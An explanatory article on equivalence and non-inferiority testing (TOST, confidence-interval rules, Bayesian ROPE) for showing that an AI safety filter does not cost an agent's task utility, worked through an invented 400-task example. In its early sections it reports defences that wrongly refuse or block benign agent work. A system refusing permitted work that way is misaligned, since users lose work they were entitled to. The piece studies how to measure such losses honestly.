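# Equivalence testing with pre-declared margins: showing that a safety intervention does not cost task utility

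## Why a non-significant drop in utility does not show that a safety measure is free

Equivalence testing is a statistical method for showing that two things differ by too little to matter. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) traces it to drug regulation, where the maker of a generic medicine has to show that the body absorbs it much as it absorbs the original. A similar problem comes up in AI safety when a team adds a safeguard to a useful system and wants to say that the system is as useful as before. An ordinary significance test that finds no statistically significant difference in performance with and without the safeguard does not show this, though teams often report that it does.

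### What safeguards can cost

A safety intervention is any change meant to make an AI system behave more safely, such as a filter, a defence against attackers or further training. Many recent interventions apply to agents, which are language models that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a payment service.

The most obvious way a safety measure reduces utility is by refusing harmless work. *MirrorGuard* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer through its screen, counts the benign tasks that each defence wrongly blocks or refuses, since each one fails immediately. Defences can also disrupt a task partway through. Some defences against prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in the material an agent reads) discard everything a tool returned once they flag it, including what the agent needed, and *PIPETTE* (2026) reports that stricter designs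 can also block legitimate tool calls. Training can erode skills too. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), a round of preference tuning, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, lowered accuracy by 0.55 to 30.16 points, depending on the task. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) tested defences for an agent's long-term memory in a set-up where the whole run stops if the call to the screening model keeps failing.

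Bhowmik also cites a result from AgentDojo, a test suite for agents, where a detector's false alarms cut GPT-4o's benign utility from 69.0% to 41.5%. A loss that large is obvious without a statistical test. Drops of two or three points are harder to judge, because they could easily be chance but could also matter a good deal to people who use the system every day.

Researchers use several names for these losses, and use them inconsistently. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the "alignment tax" as a model's score on a general test suite before safety training minus its score afterwards. *MirrorGuard* uses "safety tax" for harmless instructions that a defence flags as malicious. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) uses the same term for damage to reasoning, and introduces "safety cost" for the overall loss of usefulness on benign requests. It is simpler to define the measures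 themselves.

Utility is the share of all assigned tasks that the system does correctly, or another stated score of useful work. Blocked runs are included in the count, because leaving them out would hide part of the loss the team set out to measure. Completion is the share of runs that reach a final result instead of stopping, timing out, crashing or running into a block. The unsafe rate is the share of runs in which the system takes an action or gives an output that the team defined beforehand as unsafe. For each measure, Δ is the value with the intervention minus the value without it, in percentage points, so a negative Δ on utility is a loss.

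### An approval filter and 400 tasks

In an invented example, a team adds an approval filter to an agent that uses tools to do office work. The filter is a program that inspects each action the agent proposes and either allows or blocks it. To measure how much the filter reduces the agent's utility, the team runs each of 400 tasks once without the filter and once with it. Statisticians call this a paired design because the team compares the two results for each task.

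On 356 tasks the two runs end alike, both right or both wrong. The agent gets 26 tasks right without the filter and wrong with it, and 18 tasks the other way round. Utility has fallen by 8 tasks in 400:

Δ = (18 − 26) / 400 = −2.0 percentage points

Some of the 18 gains may have appeared because a filter can occasionally stop an agent from making a mistake, but gains also appear because agents behave differently from one run to the next. Bhowmik ran the same undefended system three times with the model's deliberate randomness turned off, and its accuracy on a single conversation still varied by up to 3.0 points. One defence that never blocked anything appeared to raise accuracy on one conversation by 9 points. With this much variation, a fall of 2 points could be noise.

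An ordinary difference test addresses exactly this possibility. It starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that the data may or may not lead the team to reject, and here the assumption is that the true difference is zero. (The true difference is the one the team would find with an unlimited supply of such tasks.) The standard error is a measure of how far the result of a study of this size typically lands from the true value by chance. With paired results it depends on how many tasks changed:

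SE = √(26 + 18 − 8²/400) / 400 ≈ 1.66 percentage points

The observed loss lies 2.0 / 1.66, or about 1.2, standard errors from zero. If the filter made no difference, a study like this one would still show a gap of 2 points or more, in either direction, about 23% of the time, so the p-value is about 0.23. The error level α, which is the risk the team accepts of rejecting a true null hypothesis, is 0.05 by convention. Since 0.23 is well above 0.05, the difference is not statistically significant. The team can correctly report that it found no significant reduction in utility, but it cannot conclude from this that the filter does not reduce utility.

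### What the result leaves open

The calculation assumed that the filter does not reduce utility, so it can hardly be evidence for that assumption. A p-value of 0.23 means that results like these would occur fairly often if the assumption were true. It is not the probability that the assumption is true, and it does not measure how often a filter that reduces utility would produce the same results.

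Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner explain in *Beyond “non-significant” results* that a result can be non-significant because there is no meaningful difference, or because the study was too small or its data too variable to detect one. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) also warns engineers and computer scientists that a non-significant p-value is consistent with both equivalence and too little data.

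A confidence interval shows the ambiguity. It is a range computed so that, over repeated studies, it contains the true value at a stated rate. The 95% interval in the example extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed difference, from −5.2 to +1.2 points. It includes zero, which is equivalent to p > 0.05, but it also includes −5, a loss of one task in twenty. A true loss of 4 points fits these data about as well as no loss, since both lie 2 points from the observed difference. Reading the result as support for no loss singles out zero and ignores the other values in the interval.

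A study's power is the probability that it will establish its claim if the true difference has a given value. If the filter really lowers utility by 3 points, and task outcomes change between runs as often as they did here, a difference test on 400 tasks would reach significance only about 44% of the time. More than half of such studies would therefore find no significant drop, even though the drop is real.

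This problem is worse in smaller studies. In the next table, the loss stays at 2.0 points and the share of changed tasks at 11%, and only the number of tasks varies.

| Tasks | Lost | Gained | Difference (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 13 | 9 | −2.0 | 0.39 |
| 400 | 26 | 18 | −2.0 | 0.23 |
| 1,600 | 104 | 72 | −2.0 | 0.016 |

The filter reduces utility as much in the top row as in the bottom one. If non-significance counted as a pass, the team that ran 200 tasks would pass comfortably and the team that ran 1,600 would fail. With 100 tasks, a team could lose 8 successes and gain 3, a net fall of 5 points, and still pass. This rewards running fewer tasks, which is a bad incentive in safety research, where the people who run the test often built the safeguard.

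The same problem occurs with real data. Av‐Gay, Parajulee and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating rural health outcomes*, compared rural and larger hospitals in British Columbia. Among the lowest-risk hernia patients, complications followed 1.2% of operations at the rural hospitals and 1.7% at the larger ones. They then simulated studies in which that gap was real, each with the 7,460 operations their records allowed, and a standard analysis detected the gap in about 14% of them. Noise can hide a real effect as much as a small sample can. Pater (2004), in *Equivalence and noninferiority trials*, notes that ondansetron, an effective anti-nausea drug, showed no effect in many trials against a placebo. The share of patients who suffered nausea and vomiting in those trials ranged from 10% to 96%, and variation on that scale can easily hide a drug's effect. Concluding from those trials that ondansetron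 is no better than a placebo would be the same mistake as concluding from a non-significant drop in utility that the approval filter does not reduce utility.

Bhowmik avoids the error in a study that resembles the invented one. One of the defences was a reranker, which checks each stored memory when the agent retrieves it and drops any it classifies as untrustworthy. With it in place, four questions went from right to wrong and six from wrong to right. McNemar's test, a difference test that uses only the items whose result changed, gave p = 0.75, and the 95% interval for the change in accuracy ran from −2.6 to +3.8 points. Bhowmik reads this as "no detectable cost, not zero cost". Caution was also warranted because the reranker had withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of the questions, and in an audit of 50 dropped memories, the content of only two justified dropping them.

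### Reversing the burden of proof

An equivalence test starts from the opposite null hypothesis, that the intervention makes a difference large enough to matter, and the team has to collect data that reject it. Before seeing the data, the team fixes a margin δ, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. Equivalence means that the true difference lies between −δ and +δ. The standard procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST), requires the team to reject both a loss of δ or more and a gain of δ or more. A team that worries only about losses can test for non-inferiority instead, the one-sided claim that the system with the intervention is not worse by δ or more.

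The reversal changes which mistake α controls. In a difference test, α limits the risk of concluding that a harmless filter reduces utility. The risk of missing a real loss depends on power, which many teams never calculate. In an equivalence test, α limits the risk of accepting a filter whose true loss is at least as large as the margin. According to the University of Oxford's account of the work by Tomek and colleagues, a small or noisy study will usually be inconclusive, so a team has to run enough tasks to support a claim of no meaningful loss. With a margin of 2 points, the team with the approval filter could not make that claim, because it observed a loss of 2 points.

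A result can be both statistically significant and negligible, because difference tests and equivalence tests test for different things. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) examines how the software wrapped around a language model affects its measured safety. One such wrapper, ReAct, has the model alternate between reasoning and acting. It produced a significant difference (p = 0.017 after correction for multiple comparisons) that was also equivalent to zero within a margin of 2 points, so a difference test alone would have made ReAct look like a problem.

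### How common the mistake is

Medical researchers have known about this error for decades. *Claims of equivalence in medical research* (Greene et al., 2000) reviewed 88 original clinical studies, published from 1992 through 1996, whose main claim was that two treatments or procedures were equivalent. Of these, 67% declared equivalence after a test for superiority found no significant difference, and another 10% offered no statistical evaluation of the claim. Only 23% set a boundary for equivalence and confirmed it with an appropriate test, even though researchers whose main claim is equivalence have more reason than most to get the method right. A quarter of the studies had 20 patients or fewer per group, a sample size at which the table above suggests problems are likely.

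The survey is old, and medical practice may have improved since, but a similar error is common in more recent psychology articles. In *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) read the discussion sections of 599 articles from 2009, 2015 and 2021. They estimate that 76% to 85% of the articles that discussed a non-significant finding treated it as a sign that the effect does not exist. Murphy and colleagues counted any discussion of a non-significant finding, while Greene et al. counted only papers built around an equivalence claim, so these figures do not show that the problem has worsened since the 1990s.

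The same warning has become frequent in AI evaluation in 2026. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 published claims that a compressed model, one shrunk to reduce running costs, performs as well as the original. These claims have the same form as the claim that a safety intervention preserves task utility. None of the 16 sources stated a margin in advance. Ten used words such as "negligible" without a number, and the other six cited a result they had already measured. Singh adds that the claims may well be true and that the 16 sources do not represent the whole field.

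Singh's larger collection of public test results includes 1,398 comparisons between older compressed models and their originals, of which 1,027 showed no significant difference. For 967 of those 1,027 (about 94%), the data were also insufficient to establish equivalence within 2 points. Taking "not significant" to mean "the same" in those cases would have gone beyond the evidence.

Knopov and Shvai warn about machine-learning papers that call a new training method "on par" with an old one after two or three runs of each. Their example is Knopov's own earlier study, which compared two methods on a score from 0 to 1 and found them within 0.006 of each other. An equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 did not show that the methods were equivalent (p = 0.33), because the study had only two runs per method.

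## Two one-sided tests and the confidence-interval rule

Suppose the team with the approval filter decided, before running any tasks, that a change in utility would matter only if it reached 5 points, or one task in twenty. The margin δ is then 5 points. To claim that utility is equivalent with and without the filter, the team has to reject two null hypotheses:

Loss hypothesis: Δ ≤ −δ (the filter lowers utility by 5 points or more)

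Gain hypothesis: Δ ≥ +δ (the filter raises utility by 5 points or more)

The team tests two hypotheses, that the difference is −5 or lower and that it is +5 or higher. It checks each with a one-sided test, which counts evidence in one direction only. If the team rejects both, it concludes that the difference is between −5 and +5.

### The two tests on 400 tasks

Since Δ stands for the true difference in these hypotheses, write d for the difference the team observed, −2.0 points. Its standard error is 1.655 points. For each hypothesis the team calculates how many standard errors separate d from the edge of the margin:

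T₋ = (d + δ) / SE = (−2.0 + 5) / 1.655 ≈ 1.81

T₊ = (d − δ) / SE = (−2.0 − 5) / 1.655 ≈ −4.23

A large positive T₋ is evidence against the loss hypothesis, and a large negative T₊ is evidence against the gain hypothesis. If the filter lowered utility by 5 points, a study like this one would show a difference of −2.0 or better about 3.5% of the time, so the p-value for the loss hypothesis is 0.035. If the filter raised utility by 5 points, the probability of a result of −2.0 or worse would be about 0.00001, which is the p-value for the gain hypothesis. Both calculations place the true difference at the edge of the margin because that is the hardest case to rule out. A true loss of 8 points, for example, would make a result of −2.0 or better even less likely.

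The TOST p-value is the larger of the two one-sided p-values, here 0.035, because the team needs both tests to reject. Since 0.035 is below 0.05, the team can declare equivalence within 5 points. The difference test on the same 400 tasks gave a p-value of 0.23 and supported no conclusion.

This is a narrow pass. If one of the 18 tasks that the agent gained had been a loss instead, the observed difference would have been −2.5 points and the p-value about 0.065, so the team could not have made its claim. The team has evidence against a loss of 5 points or more, but a loss of 3 or 4 points remains quite possible.

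### The same verdict from a confidence interval

The team could have reached this verdict without calculating either p-value, by looking at a confidence interval. Let z be the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. For α = 0.05, z is 1.645. The team rejects the loss hypothesis when T₋ is greater than z, and rearranging that condition gives

(d + δ) / SE > z, which is the same as d − z × SE > −δ

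It rejects the gain hypothesis when T₊ is less than −z, which gives

(d − δ) / SE < −z, which is the same as d + z × SE < +δ

The quantities d − z × SE and d + z × SE are the ends of a confidence interval around d, so the team rejects both hypotheses exactly when the whole interval lies between −δ and +δ. The interval leaves a probability of α beyond each end, so its confidence level is 1 − 2α. With α at 5%, this is a 90% interval.

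In the example, the interval extends 1.645 × 1.655 ≈ 2.7 points on either side of −2.0, from −4.7 to +0.7. Both ends lie between −5 and +5, which agrees with the p-value.

The same proof works for small samples if z is replaced by a somewhat larger value from Student's t distribution, which allows for the extra uncertainty in an estimated standard error. Knopov and Shvai prove the rule in that form and recommend reporting the interval together with the margin. Readers can then see the direction of any remaining difference and how much the verdict depends on the choice of δ. For example, a reader who would accept a loss of at most 4 points can see that an interval reaching −4.7 does not rule out a larger loss.

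### Why two tests at 5% need no correction

TOST involves two tests, but neither has to be made stricter, because equivalence is declared only when both succeed. Researchers who run several tests usually do have to make each one stricter if any single success would count as a finding. For example, if a team runs two independent tests at the 5% level and announces a finding when either one succeeds, its risk of a false announcement is nearly 10%.

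Running two tests at the 5% level does not raise the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence above 5%, because the team has to reject both hypotheses to declare it. Suppose the filter really lowers task utility by 5 points or more. The loss hypothesis is then true, and the one-sided test limits the chance of rejecting it to 5%. The team must also reject the gain hypothesis, and this extra requirement cannot make a mistaken declaration more likely. The same argument applies, with the hypotheses exchanged, if the filter really raises utility by 5 points or more. The two hypotheses cannot both be true, so the team can never wrongly reject more than one.

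Statisticians call this the intersection-union principle. The overall null hypothesis is a union (a large loss or a large gain), and the results that lead to a declaration of equivalence are an intersection (those that reject both). *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets* (Berger and Hsu, 1996) is the standard reference for applying the principle to equivalence.

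In the running example, the team declares equivalence whenever the observed difference is within about 2.3 points of zero. If the filter actually lowers task utility by exactly 5 points, the team would declare equivalence in almost exactly 5% of repeated studies, falling to about 0.2% if the drop is 7 points.

### 90% and 95% intervals

A 90% interval gives a team the conventional 5% risk of wrongly accepting a filter that reduces task utility too much, though it may look like a lower standard to readers used to 95% intervals. The interval lies entirely above the true value 5% of the time and entirely below it another 5%, and only the first error can lead the team to accept such a filter.

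Berger and Hsu also describe confidence sets with level 1 − α, so a 5% test corresponds to a 95% set. One such set is the 90% interval, extended if necessary to include zero. Because this interval always contains zero, it can exclude a true loss only by lying entirely above it, or a true gain only by lying entirely below it. Each error has a probability of at most 5%, so the interval contains the true difference at least 95% of the time. Extending the interval to zero never moves it across the margin, so the verdict stays the same.

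The level can still change the result in close cases. In the example, the ordinary 95% interval runs from −5.2 to +1.2 and crosses the margin. Requiring this interval to lie inside the margins is the same as running both one-sided tests at 2.5%, and the p-value of 0.035 is above 0.025. The team can therefore declare equivalence at the customary 5% level but not at 2.5%, even though the tasks and margin are the same. Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, describes the same situation in medicine, where two trials with identical results can lead to different conclusions only because they used different values of α.

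Medical practice varies on which confidence level to use. Equivalence trials typically use 90% intervals, according to *Through the looking glass* (Schumi and Wittes, 2011). Axelsson reports that the European Medicines Agency has argued for using only 95% intervals in both equivalence and non-inferiority trials. The agency's reasons include consistency with other trials and being able to use the same interval for an ordinary test of whether the new treatment is worse. The widely used CONSORT reporting guidelines are more flexible about non-inferiority trials, allowing a one-sided test at either 2.5% or 5% in some situations.

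Some of the disagreement was about which confidence level matches a test at level α. Sandie, Molinari and colleagues (2022), in *Non-inferiority test for a continuous variable with a flexible margin*, recount that one recommendation was a two-sided interval at 1 − α. Critics objected that this halves the actual error rate and loses about 10% of the power. Sandie and colleagues simulated trials in which the new treatment was worse by exactly the margin, and found that the matching two-sided level is 1 − 2α, as the proof above implies.

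At the 5% level, a team will accept a filter whose true utility loss equals the margin at most one time in twenty, and at the 2.5% level, at most one time in forty. The stricter level seems sensible if many people will rely on the result and the harm would be hard to undo, but it requires more tasks. Either level is defensible if the team chooses it before seeing the results, but not if the team switches from a 95% to a 90% interval because the first one's lower limit, −5.2, fell outside the margin.

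### A real loss inside the margin

Now suppose the team runs 4,000 tasks and the proportions stay the same, with 260 tasks lost and 180 gained. The observed difference is still −2.0 points, but the standard error falls to about 0.52 and the 90% interval narrows to [−2.9, −1.1].

The interval lies well inside the margin, so the team can declare equivalence with far more confidence than before. The interval also excludes zero, and a difference test gives a p-value of about 0.0001, so there is little doubt that the filter reduces utility. As with the ReAct wrapper, the difference is statistically significant but smaller than the margin.

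Schumi and Wittes describe a medical case with a margin of 3 and a 95% interval from −2.7 to −1.5, in which the new treatment is both "non-inferior" and "inferior" to the old one. In a summary, this wording could easily mislead, so a team in this position should report the loss as well as the verdict. This larger study supports the statement "Utility fell by about 2 points, and we can rule out a fall of 3 or more", which is more useful than "utility was equivalent" to someone deciding whether to install the filter.

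### From generic drugs to machine learning

The method began in bioequivalence studies of drugs. In many of these, called crossover studies, each volunteer takes both versions of a drug, much as the agent attempts each task with and without the filter.

The use of confidence intervals in bioequivalence studies goes back at least to a 1972 article by the statistician W. J. Westlake, cited in Senn's *Blood Simple?* (2014). For years afterwards, though, researchers usually used what Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, calls the power approach. They declared two drugs equivalent if the difference between them was not significant and the study had an estimated power of at least 80% to detect a difference as large as the margin.

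Requiring adequate statistical power as well as a non-significant difference is better than relying on non-significance alone, since it excludes very small studies. But Schuirmann, who worked at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), showed that this rule can fail a study for being more precise. In one of his examples, the margin is 20 units and the observed difference is 10. The drugs pass as equivalent with a standard error of 6 but fail with a standard error of 2, because the difference is then statistically significant. Yet the more precise study gives better evidence that the true difference is below 20.

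The next table shows the same pattern for the approval filter. The observed loss stays at 2.0 points and the margin at 5 points, and only the number of tasks changes.

| Tasks | Difference test, p-value | Estimated power to detect a 5-point loss | Passes power approach | TOST, p-value | Passes TOST at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.39 | 57% | No | 0.10 | No |
| 400 | 0.23 | 86% | Yes | 0.035 | Yes |
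| 4,000 | 0.0001 | Over 99% | No | Below 0.0001 | Yes |

Under the power approach, the filter passes with 400 tasks and fails with 4,000, because with enough data even a small loss becomes statistically significant. A team using this method would have a reason to stop collecting data early. With TOST, more data at the same observed loss can turn a fail into a pass, but not a pass into a fail.

The power approach also fails to control the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence. Many users assumed this risk was 5%, the level of their difference test. Schuirmann calculated that it could reach about 6% in a crossover study with 12 volunteers and nearly 12% in much larger ones, and that it approaches 20% as studies grow. With TOST, the risk never exceeds the level the researcher chooses. Schuirmann also pointed out that TOST always leads to the same conclusion as the interval method Westlake had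 recommended, as proved earlier.

Drug regulators adopted the rule. Under FDA guidance, a company can claim bioequivalence if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two drugs' geometric mean levels lies between 80% and 125%. These limits are symmetrical on the logarithmic scale that analysts use for these data, because 125% is the reciprocal of 80%.

Other fields adopted equivalence testing more slowly. Schuirmann wrote in 1987 that the statistics courses most science graduate students take generally did not cover hypotheses of this form. Thirty years later, the psychologist Daniël Lakens published *Equivalence Tests*, a practical primer that introduced many psychologists to TOST. Researchers in political science, economics and exercise science have also taken up equivalence testing. Knopov and Shvai found some uses of TOST in machine learning, such as testing whether a language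 model can replace human annotators, but they knew of no earlier work that applied this kind of test to differences between repeated training runs.

### The objection that TOST is too conservative

TOST makes equivalence very hard to show when data are scarce. The team can declare equivalence only if the 90% interval fits inside the margin, which is impossible if the interval is wider than the full margin, from −δ to +δ. With 100 tasks and the same share of changed outcomes, the filter would fail the test even if the team observed no difference. Schuirmann gives a less extreme case, in which the full margin is four times as wide as the standard error. Two identical drugs would then have slightly less than a 25% chance of passing.

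Statisticians formalize this complaint by calling a test biased if, for some true differences inside the margin, the chance of declaring equivalence is below α. TOST is biased in this sense because that chance falls towards zero as the standard error grows, even for two identical drugs. The risk of wrongly declaring equivalence also falls, far below the 5% the researcher was willing to accept. Critics saw this as wasteful and looked for tests that use the full 5% and have more power.

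Hauck and Anderson proposed one of the best-known alternatives to TOST, which uses the difference between the two one-sided p-values instead of the larger one. In the running example this makes no visible change, because 0.035 minus 0.00001 is still about 0.035. In a poor study, it can change the conclusion. Schuirmann gives a hypothetical example with p-values of 0.44 and 0.40. Neither one-sided test comes close to rejecting, and the TOST p-value is 0.44, but the Hauck–Anderson p-value is 0.04, so the drugs would be declared equivalent.

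For the approval filter, those numbers would mean an observed loss of about 1.3 points with a standard error of about 25 points. The 90% interval would run from roughly −42 to +39, yet under the Hauck–Anderson test the team would declare the filter equivalent within 5 points. If the standard error were even larger, the team could declare equivalence even when the observed difference was outside the margin. Schuirmann thought this unacceptable and wrote, "There is such a thing as an inadequate study". He granted that the test has advantages for moderately imprecise studies, and suggested that a compromise between the two procedures might be best. Later statisticians devised further tests to remove the bias.

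Perlman and Wu (1999) gave a more general reply in *The Emperor's New Tests*. They examined a series of problems in which critics had called likelihood ratio tests inferior because other tests with the same error level were more powerful against every alternative. A likelihood ratio test compares how well the data fit the best explanation within the null hypothesis with how well they fit the best explanation overall. TOST is a test of this type when the data are normally distributed. Perlman and Wu argued that the supposedly better tests are the flawed ones, since a test can gain power by rejecting the null hypothesis when the data do not warrant it.

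More power at the same error rate is usually good, but it cannot be the only standard for choosing a test. Suppose a team ignores its results and declares equivalence whenever it draws a marked ticket from a box in which one ticket in twenty is marked. This procedure has the required error rate of 5%. Its power is also 5%, which is higher than the power of TOST in any study too small for TOST to pass. Yet nobody would accept the draw as evidence about the filter.

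The reply seems right for safety interventions, because a test that a very noisy study can pass would bring back the incentive to run too few tasks. The conservatism of TOST also disappears quickly as data accumulate. Schuirmann found that its actual error risk is practically equal to the chosen level once the full width of the margin reaches five or six standard errors. The width is about six standard errors in the 400-task study, so a more elaborate test would gain the team almost nothing.

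### The Bayesian region of practical equivalence

A different objection is that TOST does not give the probability that the filter's effect is negligible, which is what most people want to know. The TOST p-value of 0.035, like any p-value, is not that probability.

Bayesian statisticians directly calculate the probability that an effect is negligible. They start with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each possible difference was before the study, and update it with the data to get a posterior distribution. They also define a region of practical equivalence (ROPE), which can have the same limits as the margin, and add up the posterior probability inside it. Knopov and Shvai cite 2017 work by Benavoli and colleagues that uses this approach to compare machine-learning methods.

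With a flat prior, which treats all differences as equally plausible beforehand, the posterior in the running example is a normal curve centred on −2.0 with a standard deviation of 1.655. The probability of a difference between −5 and +5 is then about 96.5%, which is 1 minus the sum of the two one-sided p-values. Under a flat prior, a rule that requires 95% posterior probability inside the region is therefore slightly stricter than TOST, because the sum of the p-values must be below 5%, not just the larger one. If a study found no difference and both p-values were 0.03, it would pass TOST but fail the Bayesian rule, with a posterior probability of 94%.

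Some Bayesians instead require the whole 95% posterior interval to lie inside the region. With a flat prior, that interval has the same limits as the ordinary 95% confidence interval, −5.2 to +1.2, so the approval filter would not pass.

The prior can make a much larger difference. Suppose the team has seen similar filters lower task utility by about 6 points, and expresses this as a normal prior centred on −6 with a standard deviation of 2. With the same 400 tasks, the probability that the effect lies inside the region is then only about 86%. If the team instead expects roughly no effect, and uses a prior centred on zero with the same standard deviation, the probability rises to 99.9%.

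Using earlier evidence helps when the evidence is good, and neither a flat prior nor TOST uses what the team knows about similar filters. But the Bayesian rule does not by itself limit how often a team accepts a filter that loses too much utility. With the prior centred on zero and a threshold of 95%, a team would accept a filter with a true loss of exactly 5 points about 47% of the time, compared with 5% under TOST. A Bayesian could answer that losses of that size are very rare under this prior. That is fair if the prior is sound, but a customer or regulator has little reason to start from the developer's optimism. For a public claim that a filter preserves utility, TOST has the advantage that its error limit does not depend on anyone's prior.

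Within the team, the question may instead be whether to install the approval filter. Lindley (1998), in *Decision Analysis and Bioequivalence Trials*, argued that determining bioequivalence is not purely a problem of inference but a decision, which researchers should make by comparing expected losses. He found that this approach gives seriously different results from the usual significance tests. The team would estimate the harm from unsafe actions that the filter prevents and the harm from office work that it blocks, weigh each by its probability, and choose the option with the lower expected harm. It might then install a filter that fails the equivalence test but prevents enough damage, or reject one that passes but prevents almost no damage.

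## What must be shown for utility, unsafe rate and completion

A team that adds an approval filter will probably want to claim that the agent still does its work, behaves more safely and does not stop halfway more often. Each claim needs its own test, which may be for equivalence, non-inferiority or superiority (an actual improvement).

| Claim | Test | What the confidence interval for Δ must show |
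|---|---|---|
| The filter does not cost utility | Non-inferiority on utility | Lower end above −δ |
| The agent performs the same with and without the filter | Equivalence on utility | Both ends between −δ and +δ |
| The filter makes the agent safer | Superiority on the unsafe rate | Upper end below 0 |
| A faster filter is no less safe than the old one | Non-inferiority on the unsafe rate | Upper end below +δ |
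| The filter does not make more runs stop early | Non-inferiority on completion | Lower end above −δ |

### Utility

The claim that an intervention does not reduce task utility still holds if utility rises. The team therefore has to reject only the hypothesis that utility fell by at least the margin, and need not rule out a gain. Kummervold, Johnsen and colleagues (2012), in *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services*, note that this kind of one-sided test needs fewer participants than an equivalence test for the same power.

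For the approval filter, with 400 tasks and a 5-point margin, the p-value is 0.035 whether the team tests for non-inferiority or equivalence, because the loss hypothesis was the harder one to reject. The choice of test matters more when the team plans the study. If the filter truly made no difference and the same share of tasks changed, the team would have about a 91% chance of showing non-inferiority and an 83% chance of showing equivalence.

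A small observed loss is not enough to pass, as *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates. Under its original rule, a model passed if its observed success rate fell by no more than 2 points, and all three model families passed. A stricter check required the lower end of the 95% interval for the change in success rate to be above −2 points. One family, Kimi, failed because its interval extended down to −5.0 points.

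Some researchers skip the margin. Kummervold and colleagues reviewed 16 telemedicine studies that claimed to test non-inferiority and found that seven had run only a difference test. *Stateful CARS* (2026), a study of agents that must obey a policy, avoids this by requiring non-inferiority on utility in its protocol.

A team that establishes non-inferiority can then test for superiority. Schumi and Wittes explain that testing in this order needs no correction for multiple tests, because a superior treatment is also non-inferior. If the interval for utility ran from +1 to +4 points, the team could say the filter had improved utility.

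### When a gain would also be a warning

Equivalence is the right test when the claim is that two systems are interchangeable. Besides generic drugs, Schumi and Wittes mention vaccine makers, who use equivalence trials to show that different production lots provoke the same immune response. An AI team that moved its filter to new software and expected nothing to change would be in a similar position. A 6-point rise would then be as much a sign of trouble as a 6-point fall.

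A large gain in utility can also be suspicious when the filter is new. A filter that only blocks actions may prevent an occasional mistake, but an 8-point gain would be surprising. Perhaps the filter's messages list the permitted actions, which gives the agent a hint and changes the task.

The scoring method may also distort measured utility. Singh changed the rule that extracts a model's final answer on a mathematics test, and measured accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same outputs. If a filter put the agent's answers into a format that the scoring program reads more easily, measured utility would rise, and this apparent gain could hide a real loss. The filter would then pass a non-inferiority test but might fail an equivalence test.

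Even an equivalence result applies only to average performance. Singh found 145 comparisons in which a compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as its original, and in 128 of them the two models got different items right.

For an ordinary claim that a filter does not reduce task utility, a non-inferiority test seems better than an equivalence test, provided the team investigates any large gain before reporting the result. An equivalence test would fail a filter that raised utility by more than the margin, which would be odd if the gain were real.

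### The unsafe rate

If the team presents the filter as a safety measure, it has to show that the unsafe rate fell. An interval from −6 to −1 points for the change would support that claim, but one from −6 to +1 would not, even though most of it lies below zero.

Non-inferiority would be too weak for the unsafe rate because it would leave the team with no reason to install the filter. Schumi and Wittes give the example of a tuberculosis treatment that may work slightly less well but has a simpler dosing schedule. Doctors accept the possible loss in exchange for the simpler schedule, just as the team accepts a possible loss of utility in exchange for a lower unsafe rate.

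*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses the same kind of exchange to define an "efficiency gain". A method has one only if its outcome is non-inferior and it uses less of at least one resource, such as human reviews or computing time. The whole 95% interval for the change in that resource's use must be below zero.

Non-inferiority is enough for the unsafe rate when the team makes a change for a reason other than safety. For example, if the team replaces the filter with a faster version and does not claim that the new version is safer, it only has to show that the unsafe rate has not risen by the margin or more.

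A statistically significant fall in the unsafe rate can still be negligible, so the team should report the interval or require a minimum reduction that it chose in advance.

### Runs that do not finish

Suppose the team tries a much stricter filter on the same 400 tasks. Without a filter, all 400 runs finish and 240 succeed. The strict filter stops 80 runs. The other 320 finish, and 208 of them succeed.

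| Measure | Without filter | With strict filter | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | 400 of 400 (100%) | 320 of 400 (80%) | −20 |
| Success among finished runs | 240 of 400 (60%) | 208 of 320 (65%) | +5 |
| Success among all assigned runs | 240 of 400 (60%) | 208 of 400 (52%) | −8 |

If the team counts only finished runs, the filter seems to improve the agent by 5 points. If it counts every assigned run, the filter makes the agent 8 points worse, which is the loss users would experience.

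The rise to 65% could occur even if the filter didn't help with any task, because blocking harder tasks removes them from the count. Suppose the agent did equally well with and without the filter on the 320 tasks that finished. It would then have solved 208 of them, or 65%, without the filter. The other 32 of its original 240 successes would be among the 80 blocked tasks, a success rate of 40%.

Comparing the two systems on only those 320 tasks would show a difference of zero, because it would leave out all 32 lost successes. With every task included, the 90% interval runs from −10.2 to −5.8 points, so the loss is clearly larger than the 5-point margin.

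Published benchmarks differ on which runs they count. *BioSecBench-Surveillance* (2026), which tests agents on tracking pathogens through their genomes, excludes refusals from its pass rate but reports them separately. This suits measuring how well a model performs when it attempts a task, but it would hide much of the utility lost to a safety filter. *SpatialBench* (2025), a test of biological data analysis, counts crashes and runs that exceed 100 steps as failures.

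*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) recommends keeping failed runs, timeouts and abstentions in the denominator when measuring success on all assigned tasks. It calls this "intention-to-assess", which resembles the medical term "intention-to-treat". In an intention-to-treat analysis, researchers count every patient in their assigned group, even those who stopped taking the drug.

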